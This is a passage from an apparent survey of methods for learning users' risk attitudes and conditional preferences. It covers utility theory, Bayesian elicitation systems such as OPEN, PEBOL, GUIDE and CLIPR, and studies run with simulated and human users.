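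Wealth affects questionnaire answers in the same way. Dohmen and colleagues asked people to imagine winning 100,000 euros and having the chance to invest some of it in an asset that was equally likely to double or halve in value over two years. Someone with logarithmic utility should invest half of her total wealth, so she would stake 50,000 euros if she owned nothing else and the whole prize if she already had another 100,000. An assistant that looked only at the stakes would wrongly conclude that she had become more willing to take risks.

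The investor's rule about her reserve may work like this too. The same dislike of having to sell at a loss may lead her to prefer bonds when her reserve is 11,000 and shares when it is 18,000. Additive utility scores savings and investments separately, so it can't produce this switch, but a curve over total wealth can.

Other people's attitudes do change with the goal. Suppose a client takes risks freely with money for travel but refuses the same gamble with his daughter's university fund, at the same total wealth. No curve over total wealth can explain this difference. The table shows how three questions could separate the two cases for a client who has $100,000 and has refused a gamble of winning $60,000 or losing $40,000 with the university fund.

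| Question | Steady logarithmic utility | Attitude that depends on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Would you accept if you had $1,000,000? | Yes | Perhaps not, if the money is still for university |
| Would you accept with the same wealth if the money were for travel? | No | Perhaps yes |
| Would you accept an even chance of winning $6,000 or losing $4,000? | Yes | Perhaps not, with the university fund |

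The second question distinguishes them best, but a goal can also change what a loss would mean. If the fees are due in September, losing the money might keep his daughter from starting. The assistant can ask, "If someone guaranteed the fees even if you lost, would you take the gamble?" If he says yes, he was avoiding the consequence of losing the money. If he still refuses, he probably objects to gambling with that money at all, and his refusal may be closer to an absolute rule.

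The logarithmic curve is a useful illustration, but it describes many people poorly. Someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility would choose between Holt and Laury's gambles, which had prizes of a few dollars, almost exactly as a risk-neutral person does, yet most of their participants were risk-averse. People seem to judge small gambles by the gain or loss itself instead of by their total wealth.

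No utility curve, logarithmic or otherwise, fits the common answers to two choices posed by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies 0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second implies the reverse. An assistant that fitted a curve to someone's answers about guaranteed payments could therefore wrongly predict their choices between two gambles with low chances of winning.

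### Should an agent copy its user's attitude?

Clatterbuck and colleagues, funded by an OpenAI research grant, ask what attitude to risk an AI agent should have when it acts for someone. They compare a proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude, with an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude is set or tightly limited by its developer. Users choose off-the-shelf tools from a menu, as employees do with pension funds.

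The case for copying a user's attitude to risk is strongest when the agent represents that user. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name represents them badly if it is much bolder or more timid than they are. People may also care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a reckless bet and wins. The client has lost nothing if she cares only about money, but the adviser has still wronged her if she minds anyone taking such risks with her savings. Users might also trust an agent more if it takes about as much risk as they would.

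One argument against having agents copy their users' attitudes to risk is that some users are reckless, which can harm other people. No one should build a self-driving car that matches the habits of a driver who goes 30 miles an hour over the limit. Developers share responsibility for what their agents do, which gives them a reason to set limits.

Copying a user's attitude to risk one decision at a time can also defeat the user's aims. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that many people would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would accept a hundred of them. The chance of losing money overall is 50% for one toss and about 7% for a hundred. An agent that copied the refusal each time would turn down a series that its user wanted. The agent could avoid this by copying the user's attitude to the whole series, but the developer would then have to find out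 which of the user's attitudes to copy.

They lean towards off-the-shelf tools, partly because good data on individual attitudes is hard to get. As a model, they reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab, in which a conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one 10.0%, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A client who chooses the conservative portfolio accepts 1.9 percentage points less return a year for a much smaller worst loss. Her choice shows the trade-off she accepts, which the description "prefers low risk" omits. It doesn't show the conditions her preference depends on, and she might choose differently next year.

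If the agent doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, it needs a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that anyone deciding for another person should then assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that denying people a chance of gains harms them too. For example, the investor left in bonds after filling her reserve loses the chance of higher returns.

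### Sorting users by a single rating

Their practical proposal uses the 0–10 general rating to sort users into five classes. Ratings of 0–1 mean extreme risk aversion, 2–3 additional risk aversion, 4–6 the default, 7–8 additional love of risk and 9–10 extreme love of risk. The developer then matches each class to behaviour in the agent's field. For international flights, the most cautious class arrives six hours early, the default class three hours and the boldest class one hour. The agent can later adjust to what the user does or says in that field, without applying the adjustment to other fields.

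The proposal sensibly avoids gambles, whose results agree poorly with one another. But a general risk rating is a poor choice for an agent with only one job. An investment assistant could ask about financial risk instead, which would take no longer and, according to Dohmen and colleagues' findings, would typically predict financial behaviour better.

A user's class can also change within months. A three-point move in the rating always changes the class, and so does a two-point move, except between 4 and 6. If a developer had sorted the Berlin participants this way, at least one in six would have changed class within six months, and probably a third or more. They were rating financial risk, but there is no obvious reason to expect a single general rating to be much steadier.

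An interface can also turn a risk class such as "cautious" into a fixed rule. How early a cautious traveller arrives at the airport depends on how bad it would be to miss the flight. She might arrive two hours early when another flight leaves an hour later, and four hours early when missing hers would mean missing a wedding. A rule such as "arrive six hours early" doesn't account for the consequences of missing the flight or the extra time spent waiting.

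The best reply is that the rating is only a starting point, and that the evidence that risk attitudes differ between areas of life is less damaging than it seems. Ratings in different areas correlate at about 0.5, only slightly below the 0.54 correlation between the Berlin participants' two answers to the same financial question, so some of the apparent difference between areas is probably noise. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a finding by Dohmen and colleagues that a single underlying component explains about 60% of the variation in people's ratings. However, people who rate several areas in one survey may give similar numbers out of habit or mood, which would make the areas look more alike than they are. Even so, placing users in a rough class that the agent can correct seems better than relying on a precise number from an unreliable gamble.

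Correcting a user's risk rating from observed behaviour works when the user's first answer was careless. It can mislead the agent about the investor, because while she is still saving, she makes the same choices as someone who always wants bonds. The agent should therefore store her rating with the area it concerns and her savings at the time.

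## Elicitation methods tested on simulated users

An assistant can consider several possible attitudes to risk for an investor and update how likely each one is after every answer, rather than rely on a single rating. Researchers usually test such systems on simulated users. A common score is regret, which is the value of the best available option minus the value of the recommended one, both measured by the user's true preferences.

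### Updating a set of guesses

Several of these systems apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given new evidence, after each answer. The system starts with many guesses about how heavily the user weighs each feature and gives each guess a probability. It asks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most, then raises the probability of the guesses that made the user's answer likely. It can then recommend the option with the highest average utility across the guesses or ask another question.

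Suppose an assistant knows that the investor's utility has the form "return − w × chance of a large loss", but doesn't know that her w is 0.2. It considers values of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6 equally likely. Its uncertainty about w is then 1.58 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

The assistant can ask her to choose between a fund with a 6% return and a 10% chance of loss and one with a 4.5% return and a 5% chance of loss. Her answer would remove 0.20 bits of uncertainty on average. If the second fund instead had a 5.9% return and a 9% chance of loss, her answer would remove only about 0.01 bits, because the funds are so similar that under all three guesses she is almost equally likely to choose either. The assistant therefore asks the first question.

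To allow for careless answers, these systems usually assume that people choose the better option more often as the gap in utility grows:

P(riskier fund) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U of riskier fund − U of safer fund))

The investor would give up about one point of return for this reduction in risk, but not one and a half, so she chooses the riskier fund. For each guess, the assistant multiplies the old probability by the chance of that answer, then divides by the total (0.527) so the new probabilities add up to 1.

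| Guess for w | Utility gap | Chance of choosing the riskier fund | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The average w falls from 0.28 to 0.17, which can change the recommendation. Suppose the investor is choosing between the fund with a 6% return and a 10% chance of loss and one with a 4.8% return and a 5% chance of loss. The assistant would have recommended the safer fund before her answer, but recommends the riskier one after it. At her true w of 0.2, the riskier fund is worth 4.0 and the safer one 3.8, so one answer has cut regret from 0.2 to zero.

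However, the loop can only find preferences that are among its guesses. If every guess is a set of fixed weights, none can represent the investor's switch from bonds to shares, no matter how many questions the assistant asks.

### OPEN and PEBOL

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combines this loop with the language model GPT-4 in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 lists ten features of the subject, such as whether a news article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The loop then picks a comparison between two options with two features each, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with an example of each option.

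About 40 people tested each version of OPEN. They answered questions about their reading for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real news articles. Versions scored higher if their predictions of these choices improved early. OPEN did better than versions in which GPT-4 chose the questions or predicted the choices from the conversation. It did much better than a version that showed people a bare list of features instead of a question in plain English.

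Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted participants' choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned from their answers. This is useful evidence about relative preferences. People may know that safety matters more to them than low fees without knowing how much more, and a series of choices can be used to estimate the difference. The study didn't test conditional preferences, because OPEN gives each feature a single weight for all circumstances.

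*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, which keeps a separate belief about how much the user likes each item instead of using feature weights. Each belief consists of two counts that start at 1, α for evidence that the user likes the item and β for evidence against. The system picks a promising or uncertain item, and a language model writes a yes-or-no question about some aspect of it, such as "Want to watch a children's movie?" A smaller language model then estimates how strongly each item's description implies the user's answer. If the user says yes and the estimate for *The Lion King* is 0.9, the film's α rises to 1.9 and its β to 1.1, which raises its expected rating from 0.5 to 0.63.

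The test used 100 simulated users, each of whom liked one of 100 items. A system scored 1 for ranking that item first, ½ for ranking it second, ⅓ for third and so on, and 0 if it was outside the top ten. Random lists would average about 0.03. After ten questions, PEBOL averaged 0.27 on restaurants, 0.18 on films and 0.17 on recipes. Gemini Pro, prompted to run the whole conversation by itself, averaged 0.17, 0.15 and 0.16. PEBOL's lead on recipes was only 0.01, and that Gemini model is now several generations old.

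PEBOL can't record a condition either, because it treats each answer as evidence independent of the rest of the conversation. If a parent says yes to children's films and then adds that this applies only when the children are at home, the system can't connect the second answer to the first.

### GUIDE

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to more kinds of question and adds a separate list of rules. Its system recommends investment portfolios, so it is closer to the investor's problem.

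GUIDE scores each portfolio on dimensions such as risk or income, and each dimension combines several measured features. Its "risk tolerance" dimension gives risk level a coefficient of −1, volatility −0.9 and the proportion of shares −0.6, while bonds get +0.6 and liquidity +0.3. A high weight on "risk tolerance" therefore favours safe portfolios, but a developer reading the record could easily assume it favours risky ones.

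The system holds 200 guesses, which Tiwari and colleagues call particles. Each is a full set of weights on the dimensions, and a portfolio's utility is the weighted sum of its scores. GUIDE picks questions by how much it expects them to reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios, so it need not pin down a weight that wouldn't change the ranking. It can learn from several kinds of answer:

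- In a paired choice, the user picks one of two portfolios, and the system updates its guesses much as in the example above.
- A direct comparison asks which of two dimensions matters more, for example income or low fees, and shifts the ratio between their weights.
- When the user writes freely, a language model gives every dimension a positive or negative score for what the text implies, and the system treats these scores as evidence about the weights.
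- If the user mentions something that no dimension covers, the language model can propose a new one, provided that it rests on measured features of the portfolios.
- Rule questions ask about limits and conditions, such as "nothing above 40% risk" or "if fees are high, I need higher returns".

GUIDE stores each rule as hard or soft, with a confidence. The final recommendation excludes every portfolio that breaks a hard rule. A soft rule multiplies the weight of each guess that conflicts with it by e^−(2 × confidence × size of the violation). For a violation of 0.5, a guess keeps about 45% of its previous weight if the confidence is 0.8, and about 82% if it is 0.2.

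Some rule questions distinguish firm limits from trade-offs. If a portfolio scores well but breaks a rule the user stated, GUIDE asks whether the rule is absolute or only a tendency, and where its cutoff lies. An assistant that had noted "avoid risk" for the investor would have good reason to ask her this.

The format still has two weaknesses for conditional preferences. First, a soft if-then rule acts only on the guesses about weights. It can change the average weights used for the recommendation, but those weights then apply whether or not the condition holds. Only a hard rule keeps its condition up to the final recommendation. Second, the user's rules are about features of the portfolios or weights on dimensions, while the investor's condition is about her own savings. GUIDE does use personal facts, such as age and income, but to adjust its guesses towards the answers that similar people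 gave in an American survey of investors.

During the conversation, GUIDE also promotes soft rules to hard ones as evidence for them accumulates, and demotes hard rules that the user's choices keep violating. Demotion sensibly guards against misunderstood answers. Promotion could go wrong for someone like the investor, because everything she chooses while her reserve is short supports a rule against shares.

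### GUIDE's five linear investors

Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on five simulated investors: an aggressive young one, a balanced one in mid-career, a conservative retiree, one who cares about sustainability and one who wants global diversification. Claude Sonnet 5 played all five, expressing their hidden weights in ordinary conversation. Every system chose from the same 75 portfolios and had 15 turns, and the researchers ran 50 simulations. The table shows average regret across all five investors. The two middle columns show simplified versions of GUIDE that could ask only for paired choices once they had their dimensions. The more basic version also lacked the survey data and could not find new dimensions.

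| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | Basic GUIDE | GUIDE with paired choices only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.269 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.233 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.111 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

Full GUIDE performed far better than OPEN and PEBOL throughout, but part of its lead may come from the set-up. The hidden preferences were weights on the portfolios' measured features. GUIDE builds its dimensions from such features, whereas OPEN had to use ten yes-or-no features that a language model generated. GUIDE also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the other two ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

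Adding only the survey data to the basic version made almost no difference (0.444 against 0.442 at turn 1), so most of the improvement probably came from the ability to find new dimensions, perhaps in combination with the survey. The extra kinds of question reduced regret by only 0.004 at turn 5. By turn 15, full GUIDE had three times the regret of the version with only paired choices, and slightly more than the basic version.

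Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a rarely used type of question, asked late, can look informative but disturb weights that already fit well. They add that in real use GUIDE would stop asking questions once progress levelled off. That seems a fair defence of GUIDE as a quick way to find weights, but it doesn't help evaluate the rules. The experiment didn't include a version of GUIDE that left out only the rule questions, so it can't show whether they helped, had no effect or caused the late rise.

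The scoring makes the rules even harder to judge. Each simulated investor's hidden utility is a weighted sum of portfolio features, with no interaction terms. The retiree has explicit limits on risk and volatility, which the simulated client uses when it answers, but the hidden utility doesn't include them. Suppose the retiree says she will accept nothing above 40% risk, and GUIDE stores this as a hard rule. If a portfolio with 45% risk has the highest weighted sum, GUIDE incurs regret for following the rule. This could partly explain why regret rose late for the retiree, but regret also rose for the aggressive young investor, whose description mentions no such limits.

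Low regret in this test therefore shows that GUIDE quickly finds a user's weights when they are fixed. The test didn't measure whether GUIDE can recover a conditional rule, because no simulated investor's true preferences included one.

### Acting on a stated preference

Some systems let the user describe what they want in a paragraph instead of answering questions. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of acting on such a description. In the utility version, a language model turns the description into a weight for each numerical feature, checks the highest-scoring option, and revises the weights if that option seems wrong. In the tournament version, the model uses the description to pick the best option from a random batch, repeats this with other batches, and then chooses among the winners.

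They tested the utility and tournament versions on rankings made by real people. In each of four tasks (two flight bookings, a headphone purchase and a university exam timetable), someone with experience of that kind of decision wrote a description and ranked the most relevant options. To see how well fixed weights could capture each person's taste, they generated 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top-scoring option was one the person had ranked. The share was 34% for one flight, 5.5% for the headphones, and about 0.2% for the other flight and the exams. The utility version did best where the share was high, while the tournament version performed more reliably across the four tasks.

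The original description of the headphones contained strict requirements, such as at least 30 hours of battery life. When a softer description replaced these requirements with preferences, the share rose from 5.5% to 24.4%, and the utility version chose much better. The tournament version did about equally well with both descriptions. Jovine and colleagues attribute the change to the missing requirements, since weighted sums handle thresholds badly. That is plausible, but the descriptions also differ in other ways. For example, price doesn't matter in the softer one, while a lower price breaks ties in the strict one.

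The description of a flight from Chicago to New York contains a conditional preference. The traveller strongly prefers to leave after 3:30 pm if he goes on Friday, but wants the earliest possible flight if he goes on Saturday. A single weight on departure time would have to favour either later or earlier flights on both days. The tournament version gives the model the whole sentence each time it compares flights, but its score reflects the overall quality of the chosen flight, so it doesn't show whether the model applied the condition.

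When the researchers deleted the user's preferences from the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's results showed no clear difference in most tasks, so some of its good choices probably reflect a general sense of what makes a good flight or pair of headphones. The other model, Llama 3.3, made better tournament choices with the description in all four tasks. Four people who read the same descriptions varied widely, and many of their top choices were not among the options the writer had ranked. Even a careful description can be read in different ways, and a follow-up question might have settled which reading was right.

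### Training a model to ask

A developer can also train a language model to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete profile of a film viewer. A large model orders the entries from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The researchers then remove the entries one at a time, starting with the most specific, and pair each incomplete profile with the question that would reveal the next missing entry. A smaller model trained on these pairs learns to begin with broad questions about genre and move on to directors or humour.

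In the test, the trained model asked at most ten questions of a simulated user that could see the full profile. The reconstructed profile was then scored by how many words and phrases it shared with the original. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, two standard measures of overlap.

Word overlap is a poor test for conditional preferences. "Likes war films except when tired" and "likes war films only when tired" share five of their six words but mean opposite things. The training also depends on what the profiles contain, and the published example lists favourite genres, themes and directors with no conditions attached. Training on such profiles would not teach a model to ask "does that depend on anything?" If it did ask, the simulated user would find nothing relevant in the profile, and the system would record "no preference".

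Scores also depended on the simulated user. The same questions got better scores when a simulated user trained for the task answered them than when Gemini, a larger model without that training, did. Gemini sometimes missed answers that were in the profile. An apparent weakness in an elicitation system can therefore come from the simulated user.

### Users who don't yet know what they want

The systems above mostly assume that the user has an answer to every sensible question. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that this is often false and that assistants should help people form preferences. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects which terrain is safe, so they can't usefully say how deep they want the tread until someone explains why it matters.

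They sort features by what a person needs before forming a preference. A question is usually enough for price, but the person may need to see examples of necklines or read an explanation of a technical fabric. A feature can fall into different groups for different people. In a study with 25 participants who imagined buying a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures don't show that the preferences were stable or well considered.

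The same paper introduces COSHOP, a benchmark with simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item but at first knows only a few of the features that matter. The assistant has five turns to ask questions, show examples and explain features before it recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the features they know by then. The assistant can therefore recommend the target item and still fail because the shopper doesn't know enough to recognise it.

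None of the five language models tested exceeded 56% in any of the three domains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but the shopper ended up with it only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. Saracay and colleagues trace the failures to reports that left out or misdescribed features, and to conversations in which the shopper learned too little.

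Their argument applies to conditions too. The question "What are your conditions for holding shares?" is unlikely to make the investor think of a broken boiler that drains her reserve, but a short example might. An assistant could also explain what selling at a loss would cost her and then ask again.

COSHOP doesn't test this kind of help, because its shoppers' preferences have no conditions. It also sets every preferred value in advance to match the target item, so a good explanation can only uncover an existing preference. In the experiments on gambles by Pedroni and colleagues, the format of a task seemed to influence the preference itself. An assistant that explains shares enthusiastically may likewise make an investor want them, and a benchmark with a fixed target can't detect this influence. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that their shoppers never forget or revise a preference,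 and that real people may do both.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

Simulated users allow some experiments that would be impractical with people. Researchers can put the same simulated investor through 50 conversations, change one part of the system and measure the effect. They can also control how reliable the answers are. Austin and colleagues replaced up to half of their simulated users' answers with random ones and found that at least one version of PEBOL still beat the language models used alone on every dataset.

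Random errors are a much easier test than conditional preferences, though, because they tend to cancel out over many questions, whereas the investor's answers while she is saving all lean in the same direction. Simulated users with fixed preferences are also steadier than the people in the surveys that Bakshi and colleagues analysed.

GUIDE's 50 simulations show how much its results vary between conversations, but they cover only five sets of preferences. Austin et al. and Tiwari et al. both call for tests with human users.

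Researchers can at least give simulated users more realistic preferences. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, includes users who ask for something that no product offers and fall back on another choice when the assistant can't find it. Others have soft preferences, with a less satisfying alternative they will accept, or unusual preferences they are unlikely to raise unprompted. The fallback is a simple conditional preference, though it depends on what the shop offers rather than on the user's own situation.

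Existing designs would need only a small change to test the investor's condition directly. Researchers could give a simulated user the utility from the earlier section on formal models, U = 10s − 2h + 5sh, where s is 1 once the reserve is full and h is 1 for shares. The assistant would interview her when she has 11,000 saved and recommend an investment. The researchers would then raise her savings to 18,000, tell the assistant, and ask it to recommend again. An assistant that had recorded only "prefers bonds" would recommend bonds both times, with a regret of 0 the first time and 3 the second.

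Even a perfect result would not show whether real people mention such conditions when an assistant asks, because the simulated investor's instructions include her conditions.

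## Elicitation studies with human participants

Researchers have to question people to learn whether they mention the conditions on their preferences. Until recently, people usually taught computers their preferences by labelling examples or writing a description. Labelling restricts them to cases that somebody else picked, and writing a description requires them to think of every awkward case alone. In October 2023, Li and colleagues proposed having a language model question the user instead, and called this generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model writes each question based on the conversation so far, and the user can answer in as many words as they like.

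### GATE's questions and results

Li and colleagues tested three versions of GATE. In one, the model invents cases for the user to judge, such as a magazine article about fusion cooking. In another, it asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoys reading about health. In the third, it asks open questions, such as what hobbies the user has and why they enjoy them. The researchers first let people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself or lost track of the task.

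Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes on one task with one method, then judged a set of test cases. Depending on the task, they said which of 16 articles they would read, in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 asked the questions and predicted the participants' judgments, so the main results come from a model that is now several generations old.

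The score was the probability that the model assigned to the participant's actual answer. If the model put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues averaged this score over the test cases, recalculated it after each minute of conversation, and added up the improvement over a model that knew nothing about the person. A method that learned quickly therefore scored higher than one that reached the same accuracy later.

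Open questions did better than labelled examples and written descriptions for articles, and better than written descriptions for email addresses. For the bread scenarios, they only matched written descriptions. The 2023 version of the paper stated that GATE outperforms existing methods, and the version published at ICLR in 2025 changed this to "match or outperform". Most of the gaps after the full five minutes were not statistically significant, which suggests that GATE learns quickly and then levels off.

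People who wrote their own descriptions overestimated how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, they rated their coverage of articles 5.3 on average before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. For the bread scenarios, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. An assistant therefore can't rely on users to notice that they have left out a condition.

Users can also state absolute rules they don't hold. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Another answered "no" when the model asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, and later accepted user@domain.edu. Li and colleagues treat that answer as noise, but the participant may have meant that an address doesn't need a full stop. When the researchers gave the same conversation to GPT-4o, a newer model, it predicted the participant would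 reject the address, as if "no" meant a full stop was forbidden.

Questions from a model might also change what people want. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the test answers of people who had answered GATE's questions with those of people who had written descriptions. The share who said yes to each case was similar in both groups. This suggests that GATE had little influence on average, though the comparison could miss individual changes that cancel out.

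### When stealing bread is acceptable

The bread task is the closest to a conditional preference. The researchers instructed the model to find out when the participant would consider stealing the bread ethical, and the test scenarios varied the circumstances of the theft. The thief might be hungry, for example, or someone might have stolen the bread from them first. All 121 participants in this task judged all 28 scenarios, so the researchers had each person's answers under many different circumstances.

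However, the average score doesn't show whether the model learned the conditions. Suppose a participant accepts the theft in 20 of the 28 scenarios. A model that answers "yes" with certainty every time scores 20/28, or about 0.71, without using any of the circumstances. Its improvement of 0.21 over a model that always answers 0.5, which scores 0.5, could therefore come entirely from learning that this person is lenient.

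Li and colleagues also report the AUROC, which better separates specific preferences from general leniency. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a case the participant accepted than to one they rejected. If the researchers calculate it separately for each participant, a model that has learned only general leniency scores 0.5, because it gives every scenario the same probability. Across the three tasks, the methods improved less on this measure than on the main one, especially with open questions, and the results varied more between people. The methods ranked in broadly the same order on both measures.

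Even a high AUROC wouldn't identify which circumstance the model had used, since two scenarios can differ in several ways. A more precise test would use pairs of scenarios that differ in one circumstance, such as a starving man taking a loaf that the baker is about to throw away and the same man taking one that the baker needs to sell. If a participant accepts the first theft and rejects the second, the model should predict both answers.

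Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with simulated users, including one described only as following a Kantian code of ethics. The simulations predicted which elicitation methods would work best for articles and email addresses, but not for the bread scenarios, where people's answers depended most on circumstances. This single task is limited evidence that simulated users are less reliable for such preferences.

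GATE keeps the whole transcript as its record of the user's preferences, so any condition the user states stays in the user's own words. The other systems in this section write a shorter record.

### Participants acting as investors

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested a conversational investment adviser on 64 people at a university and analysed the results from 60. The adviser ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model even for late 2024, when they ran the study.

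Each participant read a story of 150 to 200 words about an investor and answered the adviser's questions as that person. Of the three investors, one wanted growth and liked healthcare companies, one was conservative and wanted steady dividends, and one took risks and looked for undervalued companies. Each story contained three preferences that the adviser had to discover.

The adviser asked about a list of subjects, such as industry and acceptable risk, until it judged that it had covered them all. This typically took about five minutes. A language model then wrote down what the participant had said about each subject, or noted that there was no relevant information. These short sentences went into the adviser's instructions for the next stage.

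The researchers counted how many of the three preferences appeared in the summary. A human financial expert also interviewed three participants for each investor, using the same instructions as the model. The table shows the average share of preferences that the model and the expert each recovered.

| Investor | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and healthcare | 0.78 | 0.78 |
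| Conservative, dividends | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Risk-taker, undervalued companies | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The expert's accuracy was measured on only nine preferences per investor, so 0.78 is seven correct out of nine and 0.89 is eight. The model's slightly lower score for the conservative investor therefore means little. Its result for the risk-taker is clearly poor, since Takayanagi and colleagues put random guessing at 0.5.

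Some of the errors came from participants who confused growth stocks with value stocks, or companies that depend on the state of the economy with companies that don't. In other cases, the model recorded preferences that contradicted what the participant had said, particularly after unsure or conflicting answers. One participant wanted companies that sell non-essential goods but also wanted stocks that hold up in a recession, when people cut back on those goods.

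Takayanagi and colleagues suggest that future advisers should detect contradictions. This would help the investor with the savings threshold only if the adviser then asked her a question. She wants both bonds and shares, and a system that has missed her condition would treat those answers as contradictory. If it kept only the firmer-sounding answer, it would lose the information that her preference changes at the threshold. Asking "When would you want each one?" could recover it.

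### Advice after a faulty interview

In the second stage, each participant discussed four companies with the adviser and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. The researchers correlated this ranking with an expert's ranking for the assigned investor. A negative correlation means that the participant tended to rank the companies in the opposite order from the expert.

Participants whose adviser had no information about their investor averaged 0.11. When the adviser had the summary from the first stage, the average rose to 0.31. The average was 0.48 when the summary contained more than half of the investor's preferences, but −0.23, worse than with no summary, when it contained fewer.

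Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser with a faulty record steers people towards the wrong investments. That is plausible, but the participants' own confusion could also explain the result. Someone who mixes up growth and value stocks will probably give poor answers in the interview and rank the companies badly, whatever the adviser tells them. The averages imply that the interview failed for only about a quarter of this group, or around seven people. The researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some participants a deliberately wrong summary after a good interview.

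Participants gave the adviser similar ratings for understanding their needs whether or not it had a summary of their preferences, averaging 5.72 on a seven-point scale with the summary and 5.76 without it. In a separate comparison, participants were more willing to use a cheerful, extroverted adviser again than a cautious one (5.46 against 4.89), although they ranked the companies less accurately with the extroverted one. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a preference record is correct.

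Having participants act out a profile has the same advantages as using simulated users, but it left little to learn from asking about conditions. If the adviser had asked, "Would you take less risk if you lost your job?", a participant could only have looked for a hint in the story or made something up. Even a good answer would not have affected the score, which covered only three fixed preferences per investor. Participants also had no savings at stake, so they had no personal reason to object when the adviser misunderstood them.

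### CLIPR's written rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which turns a conversation into a numbered list of rules for a household robot or similar assistant. The language model is given about ten sample tasks, such as fetching a drink to go with a sandwich, along with the possible actions but not the user's choices. It looks for ways the options differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks about any that the conversation hasn't settled. It stops when it judges that it can write down all of the user's preferences, or when it reaches the question limit.

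Basing the questions on sample tasks ties them to decisions the assistant will face, but it also limits what the assistant asks. If every sample client were still building up savings, nothing in the options would prompt the assistant to ask what changes once the reserve is full. CLIPR's instructions partly compensate by telling the model to learn about circumstances such as company and time of day.

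An example conversation in the paper shows that a written rule can preserve a condition on a user's preference. The user says to avoid caffeine after lunch, and CLIPR generates a rule that the robot should avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch, adding that "morning is fine". This assumes that "after lunch" means after noon, but the rule still depends on the time of day.

The same conversation also produces an absolute rule. The model asks whether the user prefers cold or hot drinks with a meal, or whether it depends on the meal, and the user answers that they want cold drinks, even with hot food. CLIPR records this as "Always serve drinks cold; never hot", which drops "with a meal". Together, the two rules would allow a morning coffee only if it was iced, which the user never requested.

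CLIPR's instructions may have contributed to this. They call for clear directives and give "Always serve drinks cold, never hot" as an example. The first rule is almost identical. In another example, a user on a diet says she also likes sweet things and would prefer food that is both sweet and healthy when possible. The resulting rule is "Always prioritize healthy food options over indulgent/unhealthy alternatives." It omits her diet, which may end, and her taste for sweet things. Including an example rule with a condition, such as "Serve cold drinks with meals", would be an easy change to test.

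A recorded condition can still fail to affect the decision. In the paper's example of CLIPR choosing a drink at 3 pm from hot coffee, iced tea and cola, the model chooses iced tea and describes it as "non-caffeinated style", although ordinary iced tea contains caffeine.

### Revising the rules

An extended version, Adaptive CLIPR, can revise its rules. It tracks how often its choices are right. If recent accuracy falls far enough below the usual level, the model may ask the user a question and propose new rules. The system adopts them only if they do at least as well as the current rules on the tasks handled since the last revision.

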